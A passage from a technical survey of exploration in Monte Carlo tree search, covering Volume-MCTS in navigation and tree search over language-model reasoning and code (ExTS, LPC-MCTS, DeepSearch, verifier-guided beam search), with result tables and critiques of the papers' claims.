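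The Go versions also explored much less than the theory assumes. They backed up averages because maximums passed on the networks' errors. At a fixed temperature, random choices lower the average. For example, if two actions are worth 0 and 2, a temperature of 1 gives an average of 1.76 instead of 2. The temperature therefore has to fall towards zero, and the share of choices guaranteed to a worse-looking move falls with it. The remaining exploration comes from occasionally drawing a move from the network's policy. This accounts for about 12% of choices after 5,000 visits, so a move with a prior of 0.1% gets roughly one visit in 8,500. Tuning reduced ε, the amount of uniform choice, to 0.001, the lowest value tried.

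### Counting states instead of branches

Random choice still treats every sequence of actions as a separate place to look, which is very wasteful in navigation. On an open grid, 25 moves in four directions make about 10¹⁵ sequences, but they end on only 676 different squares. A search that recognised squares it had already reached could cover them all quickly.

Schramm and Boularias (2024), in *Provably Efficient Long-Horizon Exploration in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, built this idea into an AlphaZero-like algorithm called Volume-MCTS. The search aims for a high average return from the nodes it expands, minus a penalty for covering the state space unevenly. The solution to this objective gives each node n a probability of expansion of

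w · Vol(n) / (a − V(n)).

Vol(n) is the share of the state space that belongs to node n, such as all the points closer to n than to any other node. V(n) is the node's estimated return, and a is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight w is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of expansions so far.

If all returns are zero, a node's probability of being expanded equals its volume. When a hundred nodes share one half of the space and a single node has the other half, that node gets half of all expansions. Rapidly exploring random trees (RRT), a standard method in robotics, work this way. They pick a random point in space and extend the tree from the nearest node.

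Schramm and Boularias derive a second known method, count-based exploration, from nearly the same objective. This method is common in reinforcement learning and adds a reward for reaching states with few earlier visits nearby. They derive it approximately by using a different measure of unevenness in the penalty and having the search always take the action that improves the objective most.

Rewards can still divert Volume-MCTS. Suppose one node has a return of 0.5 and 1% of the space, and another has a return of 0 and the remaining 99%. With w = 0.1, the second node gets about 20% of the expansions. After 100 times as many expansions, w falls to 0.01 and the second node's share falls to 2%. If the volumes stay roughly the same, the total number of expansions required grows with the square of the number the neglected region needs, as under PUCT. The advantage of Volume-MCTS is that the region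 needs fewer expansions, because they have to cover regions of space instead of all the action sequences that lead there.

The program calculates volumes quickly by using a k-d tree to divide the space into boxes with one state in each. It also estimates a state's value from nearby states, including those in other branches, so one good trajectory immediately raises the estimates for all the states near it.

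### Assumptions and guarantee

The main version of Volume-MCTS needs a bounded state space with a meaningful distance between states, deterministic actions, and rewards that depend only on the state. Its guarantee also requires that, from any state within distance δ of the path to the target, a random action has some minimum probability of landing within δ of the path's next state. Under these conditions, the search reaches the area around the t-th state of the path within O(t²) expansions with probability above one half.

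The factor in front of t² can be very large because it depends on the inverse square of the volume of a ball of radius δ/5. For δ = 0.1 in a space of volume 1, this contributes a factor of about 600,000 in two dimensions and about 10¹⁹ in six. The printed formula for the number of steps multiplies by this volume where the theorem requires division, which would wrongly make smaller targets easier to reach. This error doesn't affect the growth with t.

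None of this would remove the delay in an abstract tree like the 2007 D-chain, where every action sequence leads to a different state and there is no measure of which states are close together. Covering the states evenly then requires visiting exponentially many nodes.

### Navigation results

Schramm and Boularias compared Volume-MCTS with a version of AlphaZero for continuous actions, with and without a count-based bonus. The agent had to find a goal on the opposite side of a random maze, with 5,000 rollouts per episode. These are the average rewards in mazes where the agent moves freely in any direction:

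| Method | 3×3 tiles | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaZero with count bonus, untrained | 38 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Volume-MCTS, untrained | 46 | 38 | 31 | 7 |
| AlphaZero, trained | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaZero with count bonus, trained | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Volume-MCTS, trained | 47 | 40 | 25 | 26 |

With a simulated car that has a limited turning circle, trained Volume-MCTS scored 38 in the 4×4 maze and 26 in the 6×6 maze. The two AlphaZero versions scored 0 in both mazes.

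The trained results probably exaggerate the difference. Schramm and Boularias note that their AlphaZero runs were unstable, which they suspect came from networks learning from their own estimates. Training lowered the score of the count-based version in the 5×5 maze from 16 to 0. The untrained results are a better test of the search itself, and Volume-MCTS was still clearly ahead in them. But this version of AlphaZero keeps adding new actions at each node as visits accumulate, which produces many short branches near the start. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about PUCT with a fixed set of moves.

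Most of the advantage came from coverage. When Schramm and Boularias set all rewards to zero, which turns Volume-MCTS into a form of RRT, it still scored 33.5 in the 5×5 maze and 29.5 in the 7×7 maze, compared with 38 and 31 with rewards. In a harder simulated quadcopter task, Volume-MCTS beat AlphaZero and POLY-HOOT. It found the goal about as often as SST, a motion planner from robotics, but with shorter paths.

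The goals in these mazes were hard to find, but there was no mediocre reward near the start to draw the search away. The experiments therefore don't test how well Volume-MCTS recovers from a misleading reward.

### Related methods and later work

Pruning familiar states is an older way to force coverage. Junyent, Jonsson and Gómez (2018), in *Improving width-based planning with compact policies*, combined the novelty test of IW(1) with a learned policy. In three small mazes where the agent had to fetch a key and then reach a door, their program learned faster than AlphaZero with the same budget of 50 nodes per search. One reason is that their program trains its policy on the best reward in the tree, so it needs to find a good branch only once, whereas AlphaZero trains on visit counts and must visit the branch several times before its policy changes much. *Count-based Novelty Exploration in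 Classical Planning* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no novelty test with counts of how often a feature has appeared.

*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) uses MCTS for goals that depend on all the states an agent visits, such as covering an area evenly. It adds a record of past visits to each state in the tree and proves that the plan becomes optimal as the number of iterations approaches infinity. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) also makes coverage the explicit objective, but uses it to train a policy before any reward is known rather than to guide tree search.

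*SUN* (2026) tests another reinforcement-learning method in grid worlds. All the methods compared there reached every state, but some spent most of their visits in a few areas. This unevenness doesn't matter for first-hit time, which only requires reaching each state once. In the experiments, choosing goals only for their novelty failed when the agent couldn't always reach them.

All these methods need a way to tell whether two states are alike. In a maze they can compare coordinates, but two lines of reasoning worded differently have no obvious distance between them, so Zhang and colleagues train a network to estimate the counts for text.

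## Tree search over language-model reasoning and code

A tree search can use a language model to propose its moves. In mathematical reasoning, a node is usually a problem plus the first few steps of a solution, and each action adds a step. In program search, a node is often a complete program, and the model creates child nodes by revising that program in response to test results.

A language model can continue a solution in a practically unlimited number of ways, so breadth-first search can't visit every node at a given depth. The search therefore samples a few continuations of a node and treats them as its children. The natural baseline is independent sampling, where the model writes several complete solutions from scratch.

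Scoring one node may also take several model calls or a run of a whole test suite, so many searches are limited to tens or hundreds of evaluations.

The right answer is often unavailable during the search, so rewards come from a learned judge or a small validation set. Both can give high rewards to a plausible but wrong start. In one task in *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search*, the model must deduce a molecule's structure from its spectra, and the judge can give high scores to wrong molecules with structures similar to the correct one. In another of the paper's tasks, public tests guide the search for a program, but hidden tests determine whether it is correct.

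### When the bonus outweighs the rewards

In the D-chain, the exploration bonus is too small for a very long time, but with only 100 evaluations it can be so large that the rewards hardly affect the search.

Suppose UCT divides 100 visits among ten children. After ten visits each, every child has a bonus of √(2 ln 100 / 10) = 0.96, and one more visit lowers a child's bonus by only about 0.04. The next table shows how UCT divides the visits if one child has a higher average than the other nine and the averages stay fixed:

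| Lead of the best child | Visits to the best child | Visits to each other child |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 52 | 5 |

The best child needs a lead of about 0.86 to get half of the visits. If most candidates score between 0.60 and 0.70, UCT therefore visits them almost equally often. Visits also spread out one level down, where a child with ten visits can barely try ten children of its own, so the tree stays wide and shallow.

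The obvious remedy is to lower the exploration constant, C. With C divided by ten, a child with a lead of 0.05 would get 28 visits instead of 11. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* argues that tuning C is not enough. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, constants from 1.0 to 2.0 gave success rates between 44.3% and 45.6%, while the paper's method, ExTS, reached 46.2%. But these constants differ by at most a factor of two, so a constant of 0.1 or 0.3 might have matched ExTS.

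### How ExTS spends a small budget

ExTS first stretches the differences between scores. It rescales each score so that the lowest in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1, then replaces the result r with

(e^(r/T) − 1) / (e^(1/T) − 1), with T = 0.3.

If scores range from 0.60 to 0.70, ExTS converts 0.65 to 0.16 and 0.70 to 1, so a lead of 0.05 grows to 0.84. ExTS also lowers a node's value if many of the attempts below it produced invalid output.

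The default bonus is √N / (n + 1), which is the PUCT bonus without a prior. When the parent has 2 to 26 visits, this bonus is smaller than the UCT bonus however many visits the child has, and most nodes in a small tree have few visits.

ExTS also changes how the tree grows. UCT has to try every child of a node once before it goes deeper, but ExTS lets a possible new child, called a virtual child in the paper, compete with the existing ones. It estimates the virtual child's reward by sampling from the rewards already seen below the parent, and gives it the average visit count of the existing children. In one logged decision, the parent had a single child, so both options had the same bonus of 0.212 and the choice depended on their rewards. The existing child scored 0.245 and the virtual child 0.237 on average, and the search had about a three-in-four chance of going deeper.

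A node can have at most three children at first. Later, only the root and nodes with scores in the top quarter can have more. Nodes in the bottom quarter, except the root, can have at most one child.

The paper compares ExTS with other searches at the same evaluation budget, averaging three runs. GEPA and AFlow are existing search methods designed for prompts and for workflows of model calls:

| Task | Compared search | Its result | ExTS |
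|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (prompts for multi-step questions) | GEPA | 58.6% | 64.9% |
| HoVeR (prompts for fact checking) | GEPA | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, all 182 problems | UCT | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, 82 hard problems | UCT | 18.1% | 19.1% |
| Molecules from spectra | MCTS variant | 89.8% | 91.0% |
| DROP (workflows for reading questions, F1 score) | AFlow | 87.9 | 91.0 |

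The LiveCodeBench comparison is the most relevant here because it includes ordinary UCT. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the programs, and each search had 128 evaluations per problem. The advantage of ExTS on the 82 hard problems was less than one extra problem. Replacing only the bonus inside ExTS with the UCT bonus made a larger difference on some tasks. Accuracy fell from 64.9% to 58.4% on HotpotQA and from 91.0% to 89.0% on the molecules, but rose from 50.5% to 51.3% on HoVeR.

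The measured tree shapes do not clearly support the paper's explanation. On the 92 molecules where search could improve on the first answer, the default ExTS built shallower trees than the MCTS variant, with an average leaf depth of 3.73 against 4.43. ExTS was nevertheless more accurate (80.1% against 77.2%).

None of these tasks isolates a misleading early score, and stretching the scores could make one harder to overcome. Take the same range of scores, from 0.60 to 0.70. Branch A always scores 0.70, while the first 20 candidates in branch B score 0.65 and the next one is the best solution. With the default bonus and the original scores, the search tries that candidate after about 44 visits. After stretching, it needs about 355, which is far more than a budget of 100. (This leaves out the other ExTS rules.)

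Raising T to 0.5 stretches the scores less and reduces the wait to about 280 visits. In the experiments, it also raised the success rate on LiveCodeBench from 46.2% to 47.4% and accuracy on the molecules from 91.0% to 91.2%. The paper attributes these gains to weak validation scores, which make it risky to commit too strongly to the current leader.

### Different wordings of the same idea

Zhang and colleagues identify another way UCT's exploration bonus wastes a small search budget. A language model may word the same idea in several ways, and UCT counts visits to each version separately. In one of their logged trees, the search had visited a branch eight times when two new branches appeared. One reworded the first branch's substitution, and the other used a different identity. UCT gave both the same bonus because each had one visit.

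They call this count fragmentation and calculate its effect on regret in a bandit problem. Suppose every inferior idea has m equivalent versions, and let Δ be the gap between its mean reward and that of the best idea. After T plays, UCB1 with separate counts has played the versions of one inferior idea about 2m ln T / Δ² times in total. With a shared count, the total is about 2 ln T / Δ². For large T, separate counts therefore multiply the cumulative regret by m.

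The same factor applies to a fixed finite tree in the limit. The proof assumes that the best action at each node has no equivalent versions and that the shared-count search can identify which actions are equivalent.

The effect can also be large with a small budget. Suppose nine children contain the same wrong idea and a tenth contains a different idea whose higher reward first appears on its 21st visit. If all ten have the same average until then, UCT needs about 200 trajectories to reach that visit with separate counts, but about 40 if the nine share a count. Sharing counts doesn't remove the exponential delay that a misleading reward can cause, because the lower bound on that delay doesn't depend on the exploration bonus of the better-looking branch.

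### Learning a count for text

Zhang and colleagues propose LPC-MCTS (learned pseudo-count MCTS), which uses the language model's internal representation of a branch's text to estimate how familiar the branch is. A small network produces the estimate. Each time the search encounters a representation, the program generates a random list of 20 values, each +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict that list.

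The network can't predict random values, so its best output for a representation it has been trained on n times is the average of the n lists. The random values partly cancel out, and the expected square of each averaged value is 1/n. The program inverts this to get an estimated count. Similar representations produce similar outputs, so visits to one branch can raise the estimated count of another.

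To score a whole branch, the program selects the 30% of its tokens (words or parts of words) that look least familiar. It drops the isolated ones of these, averages the scores of the rest and converts the average into a count. This count replaces the number of visits in the UCT bonus, but the averages of past rewards still use real visits.

Zhang and colleagues tested LPC-MCTS on five sets of competition mathematics problems: AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, HMMT February 2025 and BRUMO 2025. They also used seven question-answering benchmarks where the model can search Wikipedia: NQ, TriviaQA, PopQA, HotpotQA, 2Wiki, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers, with tree search used in both training and testing:

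| Model and task | Standard counts throughout | Learned counts in training only | Learned counts throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 27.8 | 29.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 62.1 | 63.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions | 44.6 | 46.3 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, questions | 43.5 | 44.7 | 45.2 |

The last two columns use the same trained model, so they differ only in the counts used in the test search. The gain is 3.8 and 2.7 points in mathematics but only about half a point in question answering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gain is smaller in question answering because its trees offer fewer alternatives. Those trees had about 1.8 effective branches at the first level, compared with about 4 in mathematics.

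In tests with the same iteration limit, LPC-MCTS generated 22% fewer tokens than standard MCTS with Qwen3-4B and 42% fewer with Qwen2.5-7B on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. The two methods took about the same time.

The evidence that the gains come from shared counts is weaker. After 16 training updates on one branch, the estimated count rose by only 5.5% for a branch with the same reasoning pattern and fell by 3.2% for a branch with a different pattern. Most counts in the logged mathematics examples were between 3 and 12, so a 5.5% rise is less than one visit.

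The count network is also frozen during testing. A branch's estimated count stays the same however often the search visits it, so its bonus acts as a fixed score for unfamiliarity. A neglected branch's bonus no longer grows when the search visits its siblings, and UCT's guarantee that every child eventually gets another visit does not apply.

The test rewards could themselves be misleading. The program has no access to the correct answer, so it gives a reward of 1 to solutions that agree with the current majority and −1 to the others. If the first few solutions share a mistake, the search will favour more solutions with that mistake. This may help explain why, with Qwen3-4B before reinforcement learning, standard MCTS got 27.4% of the mathematics answers right while direct sampling got 30.5%. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

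### Regret bounds copied from bandits

Some papers on language-model search apply the proof of logarithmic regret for flat bandits directly to tree nodes. In *Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization*, Yu, Bastian and colleagues (2025) use UCT to turn verbal descriptions of optimisation problems into programs. At each level of the tree, the search chooses how to formulate one part of the problem, and a language model grades the finished program from −1 to 10. They claim logarithmic regret, but their proof assumes that the rewards recorded at a node are independent with a fixed mean, which is false for any node with choices below it.

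The proof's bound on the number of wrong choices also relies on a mistaken claim, that UCT can choose a worse child only if one of the two children's averages is off by at least half the gap between their means. The claim is wrong because UCT compares averages plus bonuses. Suppose the best child has an average of 8 after 98 visits and the other has an average of 7 after two, and both averages are exactly right. With the standard constant, their scores are 8.3 and 9.1, so UCT chooses the worse child.

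Even if the final bound were correct, it would be uninformative for small budgets. With a gap of one point and 100 simulations, it allows more than 1,100 visits to the worse child.

### Choosing from the whole frontier

UCT starts at the root on every pass and compares only siblings. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, instead compare all the nodes in the tree that the search has not yet expanded, which they call the frontier. The search expands the node with the highest value of

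0.4 · tanh(Q) + 0.01 · √(d / d_max),

where Q is the average reward of the node's parent, d is the node's depth and d_max is the maximum depth. The tanh function limits the first term to the range from −0.4 to 0.4. The second term is a bonus for depth, and there is no bonus for rarely visited nodes.

They use this search to find solutions for training a language model. A program checks each finished answer, giving 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong or incomplete one. On 1,200 samples from very hard mathematics problems, different selection rules gave these averages:

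| Selection rule | Iterations per tree | Seconds per tree | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | 210 | 1,180 | −0.82 |
| Frontier, no depth bonus | 188 | 1,088 | −0.65 |
| Frontier, depth bonus 0.01 · √(d / d_max) | 189 | 1,071 | −0.65 |
| Frontier, depth bonus 0.01 · d | 86 | 481 | −0.76 |

With rewards of 1 and −1, an average of −0.82 means 9% of the solutions were correct, and −0.65 means about 17% were. Frontier selection therefore roughly doubled the share of correct solutions in slightly less time.

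The standard depth bonus, which can never exceed 0.01, made almost no difference. The linear bonus reaches 0.2 at depth 20, half the maximum of the reward term. It cut the time by more than half, but only 12% of the solutions were correct.

The effect on the trained model was smaller. Adding frontier selection raised its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 62.3% to 63.0%. Wu and colleagues call this 0.7-point gain the largest single improvement, but in their results, a step that introduced a new rule for updating values gained 1.1 points.

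They also compared the complete method with further training on independently sampled solutions. Both started from the same model, which had an accuracy of 61.7%. After about 330 GPU hours, training with tree search reached 63.0%, while training with independent samples reached 61.8%. Even with 1,883 GPU hours, independent sampling reached only 62.0%.

This is good evidence for using tree search in training, but it doesn't show how misleading early scores affect the search. Only finished answers receive rewards, so a partial solution can't earn a mediocre reward. If it could, frontier selection might be slow to recover, because a neglected node's priority does not grow over time.

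### When a judge drops every good start

The clearest test of misleading early scores uses beam search. The language model writes several candidates for each step, a verifier scores the partial solutions, and the search keeps a fixed number of the best and discards the rest. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with independent sampling, with both methods producing the same number of finished solutions.

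They used two kinds of learned judge. An outcome value model predicts the probability that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and a process reward model predicts whether each step is correct. The table shows how many percentage points beam search was ahead of independent sampling in the share of problems with at least one correct solution. The model was DeepSeekMath 7B, and the problems came from MATH, a benchmark with five levels of difficulty:

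| Judge | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

Beam search helps when the search can finish only one solution, but it falls far behind independent sampling when each method can finish 32, especially on harder problems. This comparison favours beam search, because the model writes eight candidates for each partial solution that the search keeps. With the same amount of generated text, independent sampling could finish several times as many solutions.

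To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang examined failed searches that used the outcome value model. They completed each partial solution several times and counted it as viable if at least one completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark, at some step the language model produced at least one viable candidate but the value model kept none. When they generated more candidates for the first step, up to 256, more problems had a viable candidate, but the value model's selections improved little or became worse.

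These failures are examples of misleading early scores in a realistic setting. However, beam search can't return to a discarded branch, while UCT eventually can, so the experiment measures how often the judge misleads the search but not how long UCT would take to recover.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, included MCTS in a wider comparison. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with its process reward model on 23 mathematics benchmarks. The independent-sampling baseline wrote eight complete solutions and chose the one with the highest final score:

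| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of eight independent solutions | 72.7% |
| Beam search, cumulative scores | 71.9% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

The tree searches had the advantage of more computation, since they generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct in 79.8% of cases, so the judge missed many correct solutions even when it was given them in full.

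Its scores were less reliable for unfinished solutions. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. This helps explain why greedy best-first search did so badly. Greedy search depends heavily on early scores because it always expands the highest-scoring partial solution in the whole tree and stops at the first finished answer. Favouring deeper nodes raised its accuracy only to 48.1%. DeepSearch also chooses from the whole frontier, but its values come from checked final answers.

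The version of MCTS that Cinquin and colleagues tested avoids early scores by completing a solution from each new node and backing up only the judge's score for the finished solution. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that searches guided by pre-trained process reward models are much less efficient than searches that estimate a node's value by completing solutions from it.
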